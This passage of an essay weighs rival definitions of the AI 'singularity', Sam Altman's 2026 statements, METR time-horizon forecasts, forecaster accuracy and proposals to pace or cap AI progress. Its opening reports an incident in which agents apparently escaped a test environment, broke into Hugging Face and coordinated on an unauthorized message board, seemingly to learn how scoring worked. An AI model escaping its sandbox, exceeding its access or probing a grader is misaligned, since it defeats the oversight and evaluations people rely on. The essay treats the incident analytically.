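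Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, didn't think the incident showed the singularity had arrived. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that escaping a test environment would be one part of it. The other part would be an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

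This is a fair reading of the incident but an odd test for a singularity, because Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require a machine with its own goals. A perfectly obedient system that designed a better successor whenever someone asked would start one, and Good hoped for a docile machine. Vinge's definition doesn't require an escape either.

METR, the evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own tasks) had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked. That supports Jackson's view, since the purpose still came from the test. It also makes the event look stranger than it did in July, because nobody had asked the agents to organize.

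The incident is better evidence about prediction than about self-improvement. OpenAI knew roughly what the models' goal was but didn't foresee how they would pursue it. Similarly, a weaker chess player knows that a stronger opponent is trying to win but can't predict the moves, except that the rules of chess limit the opponent to legal moves.

### December 2026 and the limits on AI

Altman's tone was different in the a16z podcast released on 6 December. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that "the SF crowd" was right to speak of the eve of the singularity. Since he was agreeing with them, he may have adopted their meaning as well as their phrase.

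His usage may have varied even within that conversation. In 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a Chinese translation on the news site ifeng, he says the strangest part so far of living through the singularity is how odd time feels. In 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), another translation on the same site, he describes living through a "great change" instead.

Altman then asked for limits. He expected society to want a cap on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that, as Sanders quotes him, "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future." This is close to Vinge's concern, since Altman wanted the gap between AI and people to stay small enough for people to keep foreseeing events. If the cap held, it would postpone Vinge's singularity until people could keep up with it.

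The limit need not be permanent, because Altman expected people to get smarter. Machines might explain things to them better, or biology and brain implants might improve their minds. Hanson had argued in 1998 that a posthuman could probably explain itself to us, and Vinge had hoped that amplified human minds would keep pace. Altman's proposal works only if at least one of them was right.

Limiting how far AI gets ahead of people, as Altman wants to do, also requires a way to measure that gap. OpenAI had begun to publish the perplexity of its models, which Altman hoped would give people a feel for how quickly AI was improving. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Perplexity can show that one model predicts text better than another, but it doesn't measure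 how far either is ahead of a person.

Altman also informally estimated his own prediction horizon. In the second translation, he recalls that people in 2000 could forecast 2020 fairly accurately and people in 2020 could roughly make out 2025, but he now can't say with any confidence what will happen in 2029. By this account, the horizon has shrunk from 20 years to 5, and then to less than 3.

The trend is suggestive, but the earlier figures are too generous. Few people in 2000 foresaw smartphones, let alone the effects of a pandemic in 2020. Altman had made the opposite point about the years from 2020 to 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, which asked readers to remember how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of work.) In his best example, he said it would be hard to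 find an expert who had predicted at the start of 2026 what AI would do in mathematics by the end of the year.

### Which definition makes each statement true

| Date | Altman's statement | True if the singularity is | False if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The merge has already started | Compounding change that draws people and machines together | The arrival of a superhuman mind |
| June 2025 | We are past the event horizon | Compounding change that people will no longer stop | The arrival of a superhuman mind, which he called close but not yet built |
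| July 2026 | We are in the singularity | A period of compounding change, or AI that helps to improve AI | Full recursive self-improvement |
| December 2026 | We are on the eve of it | Full self-improvement or a superhuman mind, if either is near | A period that has already begun |

All four could be true if the singularity is a long period with a climax and "the singularity" can mean either one. Someone could then be in the period while still waiting for the climax. This reading fits Altman's favorite comparison in December. He expected the change to feel more like the Renaissance, which didn't arrive on a particular day, than the Industrial Revolution.

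Yet on this reading, "in the singularity" is a much smaller claim than it seemed in July, when Altman said, "This is the moment." He also has not said what would mark the climax. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* points out that he had said a year earlier that humanity was past the event horizon, without naming any threshold that would settle the question.

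### Does the word have a precise meaning?

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology at the University of Sydney, answered Altman at the end of July in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), published by the university. "The term has a precise meaning," they wrote. They credited Vinge with defining it in 1993 as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and starts improving itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens.

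This combines ideas with different origins. The idea of a self-improving machine comes from Good in 1965. The idea of losing the ability to predict comes from Vinge, but his singularity doesn't require an intelligent machine. Tom's Hardware credited Good with the definition and Vinge only with the name.

Journalists covering Altman in 2026 also used "singularity" for different events, which could happen years apart. ABC News described a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez described AI that surpasses humans, and Stanciuc described the point where change becomes too fast for people to follow.

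Riemer and Peter's case against Altman doesn't depend on the history, because they argued that today's AI lacks both features of their definition. A language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. To make a smarter model, people have to start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of specialized chips.

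The fixed settings matter less than they suggest. Good's machine only has to design a better machine, not change itself while it runs, so a frozen model that planned, ran and checked the training of its successor would qualify. Their stronger point is that people still start and direct the process. Epoch AI's experiments support this, and Altman agreed in December that nobody had yet pushed the button.

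Riemer and Peter also argued that intelligence has no single scale on which machines could pass us. AI beats nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fails at things any child can do. This resembles Hanson's complaint about the goldfish, and it is a good reason to distrust a phrase like "smarter than humans". But Vinge's 2007 definition avoids the problem, because a being that surpasses people in every intellectual and creative dimension is ahead of them however anyone weighs the dimensions. Their example shows that AI hadn't reached that point in July, but it doesn't show that AI never could.

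They also called the break-in a gross failure of security at OpenAI, and they objected to talk of rogue agents because it "excuses OpenAI's engineering". A badly isolated test is a much simpler explanation for a security failure than a singularity. Still, "doing exactly what we built them to do" poorly describes hundreds of agents organizing on a message board.

### What the gradual usage has going for it

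Altman's use of the term is closer than Riemer and Peter's to the oldest one, which appears in a remark that Ulam recorded and does not involve machine intelligence. In 1998, Vinge allowed that the takeoff might be gentle, and he later admitted that people might keep arguing about whether the singularity had happened.

A gradual account also matches how AI has spread. Axios wrote in August 2026 that even a rapid intelligence explosion in the labs could take much longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign how they work and people have to decide when to trust the systems. Someone waiting for a dramatic moment could miss a transformation that arrives as a long series of product releases. Altman made this point in 2017, when he wrote that "gradual processes are hard to notice".

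Almost anything can count as confirmation of Altman's account. If the singularity happens through wonders becoming routine, then people's astonishment at AI and their boredom with it are both evidence for it. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that each new thing AI can do could be taken as another sign of the singularity's arrival. A testable version would have to specify something that should not happen if the account is right, such as AI research getting no faster over the next three years.

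### Musk, Hassabis and Amodei

Elon Musk, who also leads an AI company, had been announcing the singularity since January 2026, according to Axios. In the summer he gave a reason: "AI is already superhuman at many things." In November he announced that superintelligence had now "unequivocally" come, which implies that it hadn't in January. So Musk too dated the singularity to most of a year before superintelligence, the event that would mark it for Vinge.

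Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May by telling the audience that they were standing in the foothills of the singularity. This image is more careful than Altman's because it implies that something has started but that the main event is still ahead. It doesn't commit Hassabis to a distance, and he didn't name a threshold.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential". An exponential has no special point, so the phrase emphasizes the rate of change without implying that anything has arrived or is about to. On 30 November, a few hours before Altman asked for limits on how smart AI could get, Amodei published an essay calling for a "speed limit" on its development. "Exponential" may turn out to be too mild a term, since a loop in which AI improves AI could make progress faster than exponential, which is the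 possibility that worried him.

### Is a gentle singularity good for business?

Altman's critics often suggest that he describes the singularity in whatever way helps OpenAI. Hoque made this charge in the title of *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compared many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches". Even a sympathetic newsletter writer, fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and thought the title of Altman's essay was meant to persuade.

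Altman has a clear motive for describing the singularity as gentle. Tom's Hardware compared OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion with a target of roughly $600 billion in spending on computing through 2030. A company in that position needs investors to believe that something enormous is coming and needs the public and legislators not to panic about it. The word "singularity" serves the first need, and "gentle" serves the second. Mowshowitz read much of the essay as a way of telling governments "don't regulate me".

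The same Tom's Hardware article also argued that the rising cost of a unit of capability was evidence against an intelligence explosion. Its figures don't support the claim that this cost was rising. They show that OpenAI's total bill for running its models rose fourfold in 2025, but that bill also depends on how many people use the models and how heavily.

There is also evidence against the commercial explanation. Altman already held the gradual view in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to sell, and he was already asking for worldwide coordination. In late 2026 he stopped being reassuring, which is not what a company would do to calm its customers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman proposed to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". A week later he said that his confidence in full self-improvement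 going well for people was "not super-high", and that this was a hard conclusion for a natural-born accelerationist. He also criticized his own industry for offering people abundance in exchange for their freedom, which he compared to life as a happy pet.

Altman's request for common limits could still serve OpenAI, because the limits would also bind its competitors and the request commits OpenAI to nothing until somebody agrees to it. Landymore sarcastically suggested that Altman could do something about the problem himself. Amodei, by comparison, announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The delay is a small sacrifice, but Anthropic is making it alone. If OpenAI accepted a limit that its rivals had not, the commercial explanation would be much less convincing.

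## How each definition changes what a forecast says

Altman and Musk announced the singularity without naming anything others could check. Most of the other definitions give forecasters more checkable claims to make.

| Definition | What people would have to observe | Can anyone date it in advance? | What a forecaster can say about the time after | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever-faster change (von Neumann, as Ulam recalled) | Human affairs "as we know them" coming to an end | No, since it names no quantity | Only that life will be different | Open to argument, with no agreed test |
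| Superhuman mind (Vinge) | A mind far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work | Only as a rough range | Little | Not met: AI leads in much of mathematics but lags in research judgment |
| Prediction horizon | Forecasts a given time ahead doing no better than guesses | Only from a trend in forecasters' scores | Almost nothing, for that observer | Not shown |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | AI designing better AI, with each step setting off the next | Only relative to the start of the loop | How fast capability grows, but not what it is used for | Partly under way, with people still directing the work |
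| Expanded human intelligence (Kurzweil) | Human intelligence multiplied a millionfold by merging with AI | Yes, 2045 | A great deal, if the curve continues | 19 years away, with computing prices behind his schedule |
| Explosive growth | Output growing 20% a year, or doubling in four years | Yes, with a growth model | The size of the economy, but not who controls it | Not met |
| Gradual singularity (Altman) | Wonders becoming routine | No | That life will feel fairly ordinary | Not testable as stated |

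The definitions that allow a forecast to name a year are about quantities, such as computing power or economic output. Kurzweil and the growth economists can extend past values to a threshold and read off a year, and anyone can check the result later. But such a forecast leaves out most of what people want to know about a world with superhuman minds.

Vinge's definition, by contrast, picks out an event that nearly everyone would consider important, but no single number tracks it. Anyone who uses a chart to predict its date also has to explain how the charted number relates to the quality of a mind.

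A forecast based on Good's loop gives dates relative to a starting point. A forecaster can estimate how long ten doublings of capability would take once AI does all the research, without knowing when that will be. The best evidence on the starting point comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

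A doubling is a large effect, but the loop could still depend heavily on people. METR (2026) also thought, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

No one can accurately describe in detail what lies beyond a prediction horizon, because doing so would show that the horizon wasn't there. People can still predict that forecasts will get worse, and they can check this by comparing forecasts with what happens.

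### From 27 hours to 270

METR's task-length trend is probably the most widely quoted forecast-like chart in AI. METR gives AI models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve for each model, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, T the time the task takes a person, and b how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, P is one half, so H is the model's "50% time horizon". The 80% horizon is always shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter of H.

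In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year (3.33 doublings, and 2^3.33 ≈ 10). If the trend held, the horizon in November 2027 would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

This is a prediction that the best public model would complete about half the tasks in a test. The tasks would be well-specified software problems with answers that a program can check, and each would take a skilled newcomer 270 hours. This doesn't mean that the model would work alone for 270 hours, since AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a long task has to be one that nobody could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour problems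 wouldn't count.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 270-hour model might reliably complete some seven-week projects and consistently fail at others, and a manager couldn't tell which from the horizon alone.

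The forecast also does not specify what such a model would discover. Seven weeks of work could produce routine software or the key step in a famous proof. The figure doesn't measure conduct either, because a model that tells its users about every shortcut could have the same horizon as one that hides them. The effect on society also depends on which jobs consist of tasks like these, how quickly businesses reorganize, and what governments allow.

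### How far to trust the number

The growth rate seems more certain than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If those margins apply to the November results, uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range of about 220 to 350 hours for 2027, and the error in the level widens it to roughly 100 to 800 hours.

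Changing the tasks can matter more. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in that set had times measured from people who had done them. The set also had few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that most of the human times are again estimates.

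A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship was more regular for longer tasks, which gives some support for extending the trend, but nobody knows whether it stays regular up to 270 hours.

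A larger problem is that the 270-hour forecast doesn't cover work that no program can score, because METR had too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and none was good enough, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, one Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

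In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's chart with data on the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google actually give to AI. At 80% reliability, he put the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for comparable models were about 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and 6 hours for Google (41 times as long).

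That gap is striking, though an 80% threshold probably exaggerates it. If more than a fifth of what employees ask for is impossible or badly explained, a model can't reach 80% at any task length, however capable it is. Naam's comparison is still a strong reason not to assume that a company can hand a model 27-hour jobs. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than ordinary work.

METR found that an exponential fit its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, so the trend does not contain a mathematical singularity. Growth has since sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and the latest figure is about 110. But four figures from changing sets of tasks can't establish hyperbolic growth, and they would also fit a single move to a faster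 exponential.

### Who underestimated what

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a good guess would have been six to eighteen months.

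| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
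| AI solving a famous open mathematics problem (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. By contrast, his median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

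Forecasters generally expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did, but their forecasts of economic growth were reasonably accurate. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore true of a singularity defined by what machines can do, but not of one defined by economic growth.

By contrast, of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled by August 2026, four were too optimistic, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately collects the most prominent claims. The two scorecards are consistent if famous people predict too much progress and most forecasters predict too little.

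### Wrong speed or shrinking horizon?

It is tempting to take these misses as a sign that a prediction horizon is closing in. But errors in one direction are usually evidence of something simpler. For any set of forecasts,

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose one forecaster's predictions of AI capability are always two doublings too low. A second forecaster's are two doublings too low half the time and two too high the other half. Both have a mean squared error of 4. The first can eliminate the error by adding two doublings to every forecast, but no constant adjustment would help the second. A misjudged growth rate tends to produce the first pattern, while a loss of foresight should produce errors more like the second.

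Todd's account of his own mistakes mostly fits the first pattern. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

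Ajeya Cotra's experience supports the same conclusion. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called her predictions much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Yet METR's figure in November was 27 hours. METR had changed the tasks by then, so this isn't a perfect test, but a forecaster at a real prediction horizon shouldn't come so close ten months ahead.

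The mathematics forecasts are harder to explain this way. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and finding new ideas, which was a mistake about what AI could do, not only about how fast it would improve. Still, the researchers who said 2054 could easily imagine the event but misjudged when it would come, whereas Vinge was concerned with things that people would lack the concepts to describe.

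A better test would ask whether forecasting skill at a fixed lead time falls as AI becomes more capable. Each year, someone would collect forecasts made exactly twelve months earlier on the same kinds of questions. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, B, which is the average squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Skill is then

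S = 1 − B/B₀

where B₀ is the score of a simple rule, such as extending last year's trend. If a forecaster scores 0.15 and the rule scores 0.25, skill is 0.4. At zero, the forecaster adds nothing to the rule. If the rule is itself no better than guessing, the forecaster has reached a horizon. Repeating this for leads of three months, one year and three years would show how far away the horizon was and whether it was getting closer.

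However, measuring forecasting skill only over fixed calendar periods could be misleading. When the time horizon doubled every 210 days, a one-year forecast covered 1.7 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it covers 3.3, so equally skilled forecasters would look worse. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* raises the possibility that automated research could compress many years of progress into months, which would make this effect very large. The test should therefore also measure skill at a fixed number of doublings ahead. If skill fell over a year but not over two doublings, that would only show that progress had sped up. A fall over two doublings would be much better evidence for Vinge's view that progress itself becomes harder to understand.

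The questions would also have to stay comparable in difficulty, or measured skill might fall only because their writers had moved on to harder ones. They should include conditional questions, such as how a ban on some kind of AI would change the chance of a disaster, because planners need to compare possible actions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the open problems for AI forecasting, even though the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions.

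AI forecasters also make Chislenko's point that a horizon depends on the observer relevant again. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by about 20 points per question. By the summer of 2026, they trailed by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. A person working alone might soon have a much nearer horizon than a person with a good bot. But these scores are relative, so they would look the same if people and bots were both getting worse.

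### The same future under different wordings

The effect of a definition is clearest in surveys, because organizers can give different wordings to similar groups. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, some respondents estimated the date of "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by businesses.

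The combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet asking about occupations instead of tasks made the forecast 69 years later. People also give later dates when asked how likely something is by a given year than when asked for the year by which it has a given probability.

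The group's 2022 survey came closer to the leading definitions of the singularity by asking what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. Respondents considered a vastly superhuman mind less likely, with median estimates of 10% and 60% for machines "vastly better" than humans at all professions.

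Respondents also assessed Good's argument, which the survey presented without naming him. It described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, making technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median answer was that this argument had "about an even chance" of being broadly correct. The respondents gave all these figures before most of the progress that Todd scored, and the 2054 estimate from December 2024 shows how badly outdated such figures can become.

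Forecasting websites try to avoid the problem by writing detailed rules. In 2020 Metaculus opened two questions about when the first "general" AI would arrive. The easier one requires a single system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with trained judges, score highly in programming and a wide range of academic subjects, and assemble a complicated model car. Through 2025 the median predicted dates for the two questions were several years apart.

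Rules like these let strangers agree on whether an event has happened, which is an advantage over asking about "the singularity". But the event may not be the one people care about. An AI could assemble the car and still be unable to choose a good research question. A system that can't handle physical objects could also start an intelligence explosion.

The choice of measure can even change how accurate an existing forecast looks. Todd ranks *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid takeoff that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, among the most accurate forecasts in his review, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as it described. Naam finds that it overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both assessments could be right, because Todd looked at overall progress and revenue, while Naam looked at how reliably AI does its users' work.

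### Three errors that the ambiguity permits

A claim that the singularity has arrived may be impossible to refute. AI Forecast Ledger could mark Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as a miss, because it had a date and a standard. But his announcement of November 2026 has no standard, so if someone finds work that AI still does badly, he can answer that superintelligence doesn't need to do that kind of work. Altman's gradual singularity has the same weakness.

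Another mistake is to take a date from one definition and attach the consequences of another. At 3.6 months per doubling, METR's horizon would pass 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the autumn of 2028. That calculation covers only checkable software tasks, so it doesn't give a date for Vinge's singularity, beyond which nobody can foresee anything. To get that date, a forecaster has to argue three more things, each of which may be right but none of which METR's chart supports: that the same progress extends to judgment, that it produces a mind far better than the best humans, and that people then can't follow what that mind does.

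People do read the chart this way. Naam describes forecasts of an AI singularity that rely on METR's data, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the chart often imply AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. Kurzweil's 2045 date is open to the same misuse. It comes from the price of computing, but people often quote it as the date when machines escape human control.

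People who define the singularity differently can also seem to disagree about timing when they don't. Suppose that three people all expect AI to automate its own research in 2028, a superhuman mind to appear in 2031 and economic growth to reach 20% a year in 2036. If asked when the singularity will come, a follower of Good would say 2028, a follower of Vinge would say 2031 and an economist would say 2036. Their answers differ by up to eight years, although they expect the same events in the same years.

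Two people who both predict a singularity in 2035 may seem to agree even though one expects a long economic boom and the other expects to lose all ability to foresee events. Asking each person to date the automation of research, the arrival of a superhuman mind and the rise in economic growth separately would reveal the difference.

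## How each definition changes what to plan for

Suppose two governments expect a singularity in 2031. The first expects to lose its ability to foresee events that year, so it has to put every important law, treaty and safeguard in place by 2030. The second expects change to keep accelerating through 2031 and beyond. It can pass a law in 2030, see how it works in 2031 and amend it in 2032.

The first government can try to choose good initial conditions, as Vinge advised. It can also avoid anything it couldn't undo, or wait to cross the point until it understands more. The second government can rely on feedback if it corrects its mistakes faster than new ones accumulate.

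### A century of progress in a decade

The most thorough case for acting early doesn't depend on a prediction horizon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Recursive self-improvement would help, but the paper expects roughly this pace without it, even if companies soon stop adding computing power and their methods improve more slowly. AI only has to become a meaningful substitute for human researchers. A company could then run as many copies of an AI scientist as its chips allow, without the decades it takes to train a human one.

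The danger is that technology would speed up far more than the people and institutions that have to manage it. After Hiroshima, the world had 17 years to get used to nuclear weapons before the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders only after the crisis. At ten times the pace, the crisis would have come about 20 months after Hiroshima.

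MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenges" to mean developments that force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rule through AI, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings whose welfare matters morally. If such decisions came one after another within a few years, a government might not have time to correct a mistake before facing the next decision.

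MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for a trustworthy superintelligence to handle, but give four reasons why others can't wait until one is built. Some problems arrive too early, as when AI can help design a pathogen before it can help stop one. Some opportunities close early. Countries might agree to share the resources of space while nobody knows who will get there first, but the eventual leader would have less reason to sign. Early decisions also set precedents, and some remedies take a long time, because even a superintelligent adviser couldn't make a hundred governments ratify a treaty quickly.

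This lets planners sort problems by deadline instead of by importance. A very important problem can wait if later AI will solve it better and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Planners still have to guess which problems will arrive first, and they can't do that for the "unknown unknowns" that MacAskill and Moorhouse include among their challenges.

### Slowing down or stopping

The plans for staying short of the point differ mainly in how long they would delay it. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman later asked for a cap on AI's lead over people. Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejected the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds.

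As a small first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he recalls reading the first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, when the only safe thing to do is stop. After the second essay, he changed 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the level of capability that worries him. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Under the proposed law, the six waits would total 12 to 18 months, or less if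 researchers made progress with older models during each wait.

The comparison somewhat understates how much slowing down can help. Leaving out the driver's reaction time, braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 90, though at 85 it still needs nearly nine-tenths. Whether slowing to 50 is enough depends on how far the driver can see, which for AI means how early people can detect that a system is becoming dangerous. If they would get no warning, Häggström is right that only stopping helps.

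A plan to stop also needs to address what happens next, and Lifland (2026) does this most completely in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China's government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

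Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Much of the disagreement about pausing is over how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. If it takes a year or two, the American lead might be long enough for a domestic slowdown to work. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than that lead, so his plan needs China's agreement.

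### Limits tied to measured capability

A planner can tie decisions to what AI systems can do instead of to a length of time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a perplexity level and not go beyond it until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

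Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as saying, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". In effect, he can roughly locate a prediction horizon but can't describe what lies beyond it, and the rough location is enough for a rule about where to stop.

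It also shows why a rule with a date in it could fail. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Models would take eleven months to pass through Pachocki's window at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one, so a committee that met once a year would probably miss it.

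Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but finds three drawbacks in using perplexity. One is that it describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for solving problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining result, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a better pretraining result than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 is the weaker model.

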